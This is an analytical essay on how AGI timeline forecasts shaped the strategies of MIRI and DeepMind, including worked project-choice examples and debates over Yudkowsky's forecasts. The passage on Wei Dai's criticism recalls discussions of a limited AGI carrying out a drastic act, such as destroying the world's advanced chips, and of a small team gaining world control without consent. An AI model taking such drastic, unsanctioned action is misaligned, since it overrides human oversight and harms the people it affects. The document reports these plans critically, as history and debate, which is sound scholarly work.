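# How beliefs about AI timelines shaped AI safety strategy, and how well those beliefs held up

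## What a timeline is and how it enters a decision

An AI timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Since 2000, founders and donors who worried about advanced AI have set up research institutes, companies and charitable funds, partly because of when they expected it to arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began as a project to build human-level AI and later called for a halt to building it. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, chose advanced AI as an area for its grants. In April 2025, a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. The accuracy of these people's estimates is a separate question from the quality of their decisions.

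The level of ability most of them had in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets it at the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, tests ten domains taken from a theory of human intelligence, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best models already qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord sets the bar a little higher. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, because the concept is useful for planning from a distance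 but less useful up close.

The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper also distinguishes between when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades to get clear productivity gains from electricity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

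Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy found that most readers took this to mean something much smaller, so it charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The jump after the industrial revolution is far larger than any other change on the chart, including those from the Black Death and the two world wars.

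A timeline can also be conditional. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, states that its dates now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed development and a predicted date passed without the event, that alone would not count against the forecast.

### Why one year is a poor summary

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is 50% likely to have arrived. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely, which leaves a 20% chance that AI arrives outside the interval.

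An invented forecast might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 3 years, a 30% chance of arriving between 3 and 10 years from now, and a 50% chance of arriving later. The median is 10 years away. Many curves fit those numbers. One is the log-normal, which is a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of the waiting time. Plotted against the waiting time itself, it rises steeply and then declines over decades. Its peak, the most likely arrival time, is about 1.3 years away. Its mean, or average waiting time, is about 28 years, because the small chance of a very long wait pulls it up. The 80% interval runs from under 2 years to more than 60.

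Someone who planned around the peak would be preparing for a date by which this forecast gives AGI only an 8% chance of having arrived. The mean is also awkward, because the average wait is infinite for anyone who thinks AGI might never come. The median is still finite as long as they put that chance below half.

Real forecasts are skewed the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the peak in 2028, the median in 2030 and the end of the 80% interval after 2050, and Ord argues that everyone should plan on a similarly broad spread. Confusing the peak with the median has also led to inaccurate news reports. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers that compared the group's old peak year with a new median. The medians had also moved later, but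 by less than that comparison implied.

### From a date to a choice

A timeline affects a decision through three judgements: which kind of AI to prepare for, which people and organisations will matter when it arrives, and which projects will produce useful results in time.

If AGI comes within two or three years, its builders will probably use methods close to today's, so the results of testing safety techniques on current models may carry over. They are less likely to carry over if AGI is twenty years away. The arrival date also tends to be related to takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a later takeoff to be slower. The first is that if each improvement is hard to make, AGI takes longer to arrive and progress after it is slower too. The second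 is that AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip production, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated sooner, so a later takeoff is more likely to depend on the slower ones. Anyone planning for a late arrival can therefore expect somewhat more warning, and perhaps more help from AI systems of about human ability.

In the same research note, Forethought considers scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely does this, with no binding international agreement in place. By 2035, China may be ahead, or a newer company or a government project may have overtaken the present leaders. By 2045, Forethought rates the United States and China about equally likely to lead. These are guesses, and Forethought calls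 the note rough, but they change what is worth doing. Backing a candidate for state office makes little sense if the critical decisions fall in 2027, but much more if that candidate has until 2045 to reach national office. Building a community of safety researchers in China also looks better the later AI research is automated.

The belief that a rival will build AGI first often accompanies a short timeline, but it is a separate belief. Expecting AGI in three years does not by itself give the head of a laboratory a reason to build it. The reason comes from believing that a less careful group will otherwise build it first, and that one more laboratory at the front would improve the result. Someone could believe both and join the race while expecting AGI in thirty years, or believe neither and spend the whole budget on safety research while expecting it in three. Trends in computing power are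 evidence about when AGI will arrive, while a competitor's staff, money and intentions are evidence about the rivalry.

Whether a project will help in time depends on its lead time, which is how long it takes to produce most of its benefit. Ord estimates that a book's lead time is about five years, from planning and finding a publisher through the year or more after publication when people read it. In an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued more generally that the value of the same work depends on when it is done, and recommended spending the following decade on choosing a direction and growing the field.

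### A one-year project against a seven-year project

A small team could use the invented forecast to choose between two projects, of which it will do only one. The first takes a year. The second takes seven years but would do more good. Either project delivers its full benefit if it is finished before AGI arrives, and no benefit otherwise.

The forecast puts a 30% chance on arrival in years 3 to 10 but doesn't divide it among those years, so the team has to make an assumption. If it spreads that 30% evenly, and does the same with the 20% for the first three years, the short project has a 93% chance of finishing in time. The long project's chance is 63%, after subtracting the 20% for the first three years and four-sevenths of the 30%, or about 17%. If the long project is worth *R* times as much as the short one, it is the better choice when 0.63 × *R* is greater than 0.93, which means when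 *R* is above about 1.5.

| Where arrival falls within years 3 to 10 | Chance the seven-year project finishes in time | Ratio at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the band | 63% | 1.5 |
| All of it before year 7 | 50% | 1.9 |
| All of it after year 7 | 80% | 1.2 |

The log-normal curve gives 1.6. So the unstated part of the forecast matters if the long project is worth one and a half times as much as the short one, but not if it is worth three times as much. A team that used only the median would go wrong here, because both projects end before year ten and it would pick the long one at any ratio above 1.

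The rule that the team does only one project matters more than any of this. If the team could do a new one-year project every year for seven years, it would finish 5.4 on average before AGI arrived, and the long project would have to be worth about 8.5 short ones to match them. Without any risk from AGI, it would have to be worth 7.

The calculation also depends on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. Leverage may be higher if AI arrives early, because few people would be working on the problem, or if it arrives late, because money, staff and understanding would have had time to grow. If the team thinks its work counts three times as much in worlds where AGI arrives within three years, the flipping point rises from 1.5 to 1.9, because only the short project can help in those worlds.

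The blog Multiplier does a similar calculation for a two-year master's degree in public policy that makes the graduate 40% more effective in each later year of work. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the degree ties with starting work immediately, because five years at 1.4 equal seven years at 1. With a probability distribution over arrival dates, the degree is slightly better, and its advantage grows when the distribution covers the dates of the most important decisions instead. The degree becomes the worse choice once Multiplier triples the weight on worlds where the date falls before 2029 and cuts the weight on those after 2036 to a third. Multiplier says these weights, which reverse the result, are quite possibly wrong.

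### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

Suppose the seven-year project, if completed, is worth 1.2 times as much as the short one. By the team's own estimates, the short project has the higher expected value, 0.93 against 0.75. The team chooses the long project anyway because it would finish before the team's median forecast for AGI, which is ten years away. If AGI then arrives in year ten, the decision was still poor, even though the forecast was exactly right and the project did some good.

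In another version of the example, the long project is worth three short ones. The team chooses it, and AGI arrives in year two. Although the median was off by eight years and the work achieved nothing, the team chose well. The long project would have been the better bet even if the true chance of finishing in time had been 35% instead of 63%.

In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much people benefit from using it. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives the example of a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Its forecast scores badly on quality but still helps whoever has to warn the public. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has little value to almost anyone, even though it scores very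 well on quality.

People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds the decision maker had faced. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients and otherwise adds about five years of life. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across 140 pairs of this kind, they rated the decision higher when it succeeded in 44% of pairs, higher when it failed in 9%, and equally in the rest. The sample is small, but the test was a hard one because the same students saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answers.

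Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that someone judging a decision without knowing what the decision maker knew may reasonably learn something from a bad outcome, and that the outcomes of a series of similar decisions help correct the estimated odds for the next one. Both points apply to AI organisations, whose founders seldom wrote down probabilities. A guide from the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) focuses on the process instead: whether the decision fitted the facts and the decision maker's values, whether it was practical, and whether it left room to change course.

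### Four questions for each case

A usable record of what the people involved believed gives the level of AI they meant, the date they forecast for it, the probability if they stated one, and when they made the forecast. Later recollections are weaker evidence because people by then know more about how things went.

What did they choose, and what else could they have done with the same people and money?

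A person's timeline may not explain their decision. Sarma and colleagues note that two people can accept the same forecast and act differently because they differ in values, options, constraints and appetite for risk. If a founder would have started the same company while expecting AGI twenty years later, the expected date did not cause the decision. The founder's real motive may have been competition with a rival, and the founder may have chosen the timeline afterwards to fit that motive.

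The belief and the choice should be judged separately by how each turned out, though some forecasts can't be judged yet because their dates are still in the future. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a schedule that the industry worked to meet. Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talent to building it, so a forecaster who turns out to be right may have helped bring the date forward.

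## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from building AI to research to calling for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They used "singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and the institute set out to build that intelligence as fast as it could.

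### A deadline set by nanotechnology

The forecast that did most to shape the institute's first plan was about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, which Yudkowsky thought could wipe out humanity. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI and said that 2005 would be better. He chose 2010 as the probable deadline for beating nanotechnology, not as the most likely date for AI. In 1999 he had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest. He had also called 2020 the most realistic estimate for self-improving AI, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. On those estimates, AI would come too late unless someone sped it up.

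Yudkowsky later wrote that he would like the singularity to happen in 2005, and that he would have a reasonable chance of managing it if someone gave him $100 million a year. He said the institute would like to finish in about 2008. In 2001, the institute's best guess was that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though it called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. In a mailing-list thread titled *What's in store for 2008?*, a baby boomer said that 2025 would suit him better. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late.

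The years 2005 and 2008 were goals, but the range from 2005 to 2020 was a forecast. That forecast was wrong, although the institute never had anything close to $100 million a year.

Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called a seed AI, a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to redesign itself again. At first he hoped volunteers would write its core as open-source software. It would start as a tool that made programming cheaper, companies would build an industry around it as they had around Linux, and their improvements would flow back into the project. Soon after founding the institute, he dropped this plan in favour of a small private team because he thought he now understood seed AI well enough to need fewer resources.

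The deadline affected the scale of the effort most. Yudkowsky expected to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. He thought a group of that size could probably succeed with unlimited time, but he wanted a bigger one because time was probably limited.

The founders had no plan for making the AI safe, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, which he called "friendly AI" and people now call alignment. This was the largest change of mind in the institute's history, and it had nothing to do with when AI would arrive, since Yudkowsky would have dropped the first plan even if he had still expected AI in 2008.

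### Mathematics before machines

From about 2006 to 2012, the institute spent most of its effort on building communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to humanity's survival. It still intended to build AI itself. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a friendly AI and that the institute was the group to do it.

In 2013 the institute took its present name, handed its reasoning workshops and its annual conference to other organisations, cut back on outreach, and made mathematical research its main work. Under its new bylaws, it would create a smarter-than-human AI itself only "as necessary".

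The mathematics started from a gap in the standard theory of rational choice, which treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. A real AI would be part of the world, might rewrite its own code, and couldn't work out every consequence of what it knew. MIRI's researchers asked how such a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, a problem they called logical uncertainty. They asked how it should make decisions when it has to reason about its own reasoning. They also asked how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, which they called Vingean reflection. They studied how to build a system that tolerates its designers' errors and how to specify what it should value.

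Work like this pays off only if there is time to finish the theory and if the people who build AGI can use it. In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with some deep new insights going into a basement and writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, as quoted in Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). If AGI arrived this way, missing theory would be the main obstacle to making it safe, and the builders could apply the theory because they would be designing the system's reasoning themselves. The theory is much harder to apply to a system that a large company trains on enormous amounts of data, because nobody designs that system's reasoning directly.

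MIRI also forecast its own research progress. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists the predictions and results on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

| Research area | 2015: predicted / actual | 2016: predicted / actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related work | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 |
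| Error tolerance | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 |

These scores are weak evidence because MIRI graded its own work. Progress in the three more abstract areas met or beat the prediction every time. Progress on error tolerance and value specification, which are closer to the practical problem of controlling an AI, fell short three times out of four.

### The 2017 update

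In the same document, MIRI said its senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely than before, and gave four examples of the evidence. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would attract more talented people. Leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made AGI their stated goal, and researchers seemed more willing to think about it. Groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability. Finally, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at the board game Go.

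Only AlphaGo was evidence about how hard AGI would be to build. MIRI's staff were impressed that existing techniques, given plenty of computing power, had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest within months, without what they considered a great conceptual advance. This lowered their estimate of how many new ideas AI would need to match people in other fields.

MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, but on average they gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. In their combined estimate, a world without AGI in 2035 still had "medium-to-high probability". MIRI published no figures, so nobody will be able to score the forecast closely even when 2035 comes. A move from 25% to 40% would fit the wording, but so would many others. The direction of the change now looks right, and so does the lesson from AlphaGo,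 since companies have made great progress by scaling up existing methods.

MIRI concluded that if AGI came early, fewer important newcomers would have time to enter the field, so the organisations already in it mattered more. It therefore concentrated on exchanging ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and funders such as Open Philanthropy. MIRI also concluded that research priorities had to change, because some lines of work would no longer produce results in time and an early AGI would probably have more in common with current machine learning.

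MIRI had already been moving in both directions for other reasons. For example, after other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, MIRI had cut its general outreach to the AI field in favour of closer work with people at the main laboratories. The new timeline made MIRI move faster and more confidently. Nate Soares, the executive director, handed over much of his management and public communication work to spend more time on research.

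The document also announced that MIRI would keep its exploratory research private until at least late 2017. Staff worried that the results might help others build AGI sooner, leaving less time for alignment. They also wanted to spare researchers from weighing that danger for every new result. The worry about speeding up AGI depends mostly on a belief that theory about safe AI can also help make AI more powerful. Short timelines strengthen the worry, because losing a year matters more when fewer are left.

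### Closed research and its result

For its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) gave a fuller account of how things could go well, working backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would need a stable period to think about what it wanted, and before that someone would have to end the immediate danger from AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a "minimal aligned AGI", a safe system with only the abilities needed for a few decisive pieces of science and engineering. Building one would take an unusually careful and secure project with a lead over its rivals, and MIRI knew of no project that met this standard.

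MIRI's role was to help steer developers towards kinds of AI whose internal workings people could understand, because it expected most other kinds could not be aligned afterwards without years of delay. It planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and to raise its budget from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It spent $7.7 million in 2020.

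In November 2018, MIRI explained this work in *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). The central idea was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. A ten-year-old who tries to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused about infinity, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Georg Cantor and others later found clarifying concepts that an ordinary student can now learn. MIRI hoped to find similar concepts for alignment before AGI arrived.

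By then, MIRI kept its research private by default. Its researchers had noticed that they were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they thought more freely in meetings whose contents would stay secret. MIRI also stopped trying to build the wider field, because it thought plenty of others were doing that and too few were working directly on the central problem.

Readers pointed out drawbacks. A doctoral student feared spending a dissertation on rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader, Donald Hobson, thought AGI was far enough off that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field and would need to learn from MIRI's work. Hobson's objection is stronger the later AGI arrives, and MIRI thought it quite likely that AGI would arrive after 2035.

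Timelines explain the content of the research even less well. According to the 2017 update, shorter timelines made it more likely that AGI would resemble existing machine learning. Yet the work that most excited Soares was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that didn't use gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks. Someone guided only by timelines would have studied neural networks. MIRI looked for an alternative because it doubted that anyone could make AI trained by gradient descent safe. It gave that doubt more weight than its forecast of what kind of AI was coming, though only the forecast has proved right.

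In December 2020, MIRI reported less concrete progress than it had expected and scaled the work back. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had warned donors in 2017 that most of what it tried would not work, and the failure does not show that the project was a bad bet. Outsiders have little evidence for judging its odds of success because MIRI kept so much of the work private.

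### Calling for a halt

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and its leaders grew openly pessimistic. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. The institute changed course in 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out its priorities in January 2024. Policy work came first and aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communication would support that work, and technical research would probably rank below both.

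MIRI wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. If governments would not agree to that, it wanted them to at least prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

MIRI's timelines had become much shorter by then. In a poll of most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast for AGI was 9 years away and the mean was 14.6. The mean was higher partly because one person expected AGI to take 52 years. Most of the others expected it within ten. The median forecast corresponds to about 2032, whereas in 2017 the staff had thought there was a good chance of no AGI by 2035.

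Even so, MIRI said that its timelines had already been short before ChatGPT, although OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic. It attributed the new strategy mainly to two other changes. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had been surprised by how seriously people took its warnings. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time* was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

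The words "in time" make MIRI's argument depend on timelines. If MIRI had expected AGI in 2080, it could have started another research programme. But Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that people are not yet intelligent enough to attempt alignment, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Anyone who believes that would want a halt even if AGI were thirty years away. MIRI's short timeline mainly explains why it considered a halt urgent and made research a lower priority.

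Some at MIRI disagreed. One staff member argued in a footnote to the announcement that research was still the institute's greater strength, and doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. Since then, Yudkowsky and Soares have published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI has drafted an international agreement. At the end of 2025, MIRI thought world leaders were still far from coordinating a response.

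### Garfinkel's criticism of the forecasts

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could hope for little more than to "die with dignity". Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that many people were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger because of who he was. Garfinkel argued that they shouldn't give it more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI for a long time.

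His evidence is a list of forecasts that he says he picked because they were bad. He regards two as clear failures: that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and kill everyone by default, and that a small team at the institute would probably build a superhuman AI by about 2010.

The other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected AI to leap ahead suddenly, in one place and without much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content, and the huge amounts of computing power and data used in modern AI fit his view better. Garfinkel also thinks that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky based his estimate of a roughly 50% chance of AI catastrophe on arguments with important gaps, and that he later relied too heavily on mathematical theorems about rational agents.

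Several people objected that the two clear failures were more than twenty years old. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time and has disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and the institute had called its range of dates only a guess. Garfinkel's supporters answered that a disowned prediction is still part of a person's record. Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to trust Yudkowsky. But he stood by the charge of overconfidence, and said that founding an organisation on a belief in imminent extinction is very different from writing a silly school essay.

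Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a different objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that such people are valuable mainly for showing others which ideas to take seriously. By that standard, Ngo thought, Yudkowsky had done extremely well, since the people around him had moved strongly toward his views over ten years. Ngo added that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, the error would rarely change a grant decision.

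Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that it could change some decisions enormously. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one world in 10,000, so a donor should value that work far less. If the chance is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. Ngo answered that people should compare all the actions that follow from each view and look for a compromise, instead of taking individual probabilities from a view.

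The nanotechnology forecast is the most damaging item on the list for the history of MIRI, because it set the deadline for the institute's first plan. The list as a whole is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's later judgement, because both clear failures come from the same few years and people in the field still argue about the rest. There may never be a much better record, because Yudkowsky now considers naming particular years a harmful habit of mind and avoids it.

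### Wei Dai's criticism of the plan

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, criticises the decision to build a friendly AI but does not address the forecasts. Dai, a programmer known for work in cryptography, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since 2004. He says there were good reasons to reject the plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy, in reply to the usual defence that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be until someone tried.

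The AI would have depended on Yudkowsky's own answers to unsolved questions in moral philosophy. A small team could not have been confident of finding every hidden flaw, so it would either have refused to switch the system on, which would have made the plan pointless, or switched it on recklessly. Success would have given a few people power over the whole world without most people's consent. The plan also encouraged others to join the race. Wei Dai cites DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had learned of AGI from a talk by Yudkowsky.

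Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took up the defence partly as devil's advocate, pointed out that giving talks about AI is a separate decision from trying to build it. He doubted that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI to AGI. He also thought listing the plan's faults was beside the point, because its supporters had always considered it a very bad plan, but better than the alternatives. He believed somebody would build superintelligence anyway, and that a large government project would have had most of the same faults.

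Oliver Habryka, who has spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers, questioned whether this had been the plan. He remembered MIRI trying to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of people in power. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled internal discussions of using a limited AGI for some drastic act, such as destroying the world's advanced computer chips, though she said it was unclear how far MIRI expected to carry one out itself. Wei Dai softened his wording after talking to both of them. The 2011 video and the 2013 bylaws support his account of the earlier years, but MIRI's plans after that are less clear.

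Another participant argued that the plan was reasonable as long as MIRI built nothing until it had a real solution and had checked it many times. Wei Dai replied that experts in cryptography have published proofs that a system was secure, and others have broken the system years later because the proof rested on a mistaken assumption. He wanted thousands of researchers to examine an AI design over years or decades. MIRI could not have allowed that, because its plan required speed and secrecy.

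That requirement connects the criticism to timelines. MIRI was in a hurry partly because it expected AGI soon, but mostly because it believed someone less careful would build it first. Without that second belief, MIRI could have published its designs and waited for others to find the flaws, and much of Byrnes's defence would no longer apply.

MIRI never came close to having a working AI, so the dangers Wei Dai describes remained hypothetical. But it did lose out by passing over alternatives. In 2004 Wei Dai had suggested that the institute publicise the dangers of AI and study ways to raise human intelligence. Habryka, looking back over the old discussions, said enhancing human intelligence now looked like a much better bet. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves now recommend something close to this.

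## DeepMind: a company planned around a distant date

In 2010 Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. Legg thought AGI was most likely to arrive in about 2025, which gave the company about fifteen years, compared with the five to ten that Yudkowsky's institute had once given itself. Fifteen years was enough time to hire a large research staff and work for years without a product.

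### How Legg got to 2028

Legg formed his forecast around 2001, when he was a software engineer and had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the book convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. An algorithm that could use more of both would then become more valuable, so researchers would have good reason to look for one. Any success would make data and computers more valuable in turn and attract more investment. From these trends, he also reasoned that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected this to open the way to AGI.

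He gave that account more than twenty years after the fact. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the year before DeepMind was founded, Legg (2009) argued somewhat differently. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and predicted that they would reach a billion billion operations a second by 2020. He concluded that hardware probably wouldn't hold AGI back and that the hard part was finding the right algorithms. He was optimistic about finding them because of neuroscience. The brain seemed to learn from rewards in much the same way as some existing programs, which he took as a hint that designers were working on the right kind of algorithm. He thought the cortex was a harder problem, but guessed that machine learning would produce something able to do its job within ten years. He didn't mention growth in data.

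Frontier, a computer in Tennessee, was the first to reach that speed on the standard test, in 2022, two years later than Legg predicted. Neuroscience has mattered less than he expected. Companies built the language models of the 2020s by training them to predict enormous amounts of text, an approach much closer to the reasoning he described in 2023.

For ten years Legg had predicted human-level AI in 2025. In the 2009 post he kept 2025 as the most likely year, gave 2028 as the mean, and gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) repeated these figures on another blog that December, so they predate DeepMind.

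Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, objected in the comments that Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed with such a narrow range. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted his sample was probably biased. Legg's date was early even for enthusiasts. In AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answer from 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference was 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test, which means passing as human in conversation.

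The centre of Legg's forecast then stayed about the same, but its late end varied. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That December he described his forecast as a log-normal curve with a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028. Such a curve reaches 90% in about 2036, fourteen years earlier than the interview figure, which is a big difference for someone planning how long a company might have to survive.

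Legg also predicted in 2011 that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned for itself. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. This single network could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound.

### Why they started a company

Legg took his forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in Switzerland in 2003, according to TIME. He met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and within about a year they had started DeepMind with Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Legg's predicted date for AGI was about the same in 2003 and 2010, so the date alone can't explain why he chose a university first and a company later.

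Money and people explain more of the choice to start a company. Legg told Patel that DeepMind could take on more ambitious projects, with bigger teams, than many academic groups could. Working on AGI was also bad for an academic career. In 2009 Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, remembered it as "a very unfashionable area". A company could hire people to work on AGI openly if it found a few investors who believed in the idea. An early investor was Peter Thiel, whom the founders met through Yudkowsky.

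The reasoning behind Legg's forecast was also a reason to start a company. If AGI depended on algorithms that could use more and more computing power, whoever built it would eventually need more money than a university department has.

Hassabis has often said that the founders saw DeepMind as a twenty-year project, which would take it to about 2030. That is a later recollection, but it fits what Legg had published before they started. Twenty years was awkward for investors, since a venture capital fund usually aims to return its backers' money in about ten.

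According to a profile summarised in *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Hassabis has wanted since childhood to build AI that could answer fundamental scientific questions. Someone with that ambition could have started the same company while expecting AGI in 2050. The timeline probably mattered more to Legg, mostly because it made the project seem feasible. If he had expected AGI in 2013, a start-up would have been too late, and if he had expected it in 2080, he would have had much less reason to leave academic research.

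### Safety in the background

Legg's ideas about safety also supported forming a company. In 2009 he criticised Yudkowsky's institute for betting, as he saw it, on a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system, which he thought was almost certain to fail. He preferred something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop the unsuccessful ones, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible. He thought abstract analysis would be unreliable until people understood concretely how AGI would work.

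In the 2011 interview, he ranked AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century. He suggested that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and said that nobody had a good estimate.

Legg's approach works only if people recognise serious progress in time and have some way to make the system safe when they do. He had described how this could fail in a talk on Halloween 2009, which Wood (2009) wrote up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In his scenario, many groups would be working on brain-like designs by the early 2020s. A few would get promising results and then access to the largest supercomputers, but nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe. Apart from the resemblance to the brain, this described the early 2020s well.

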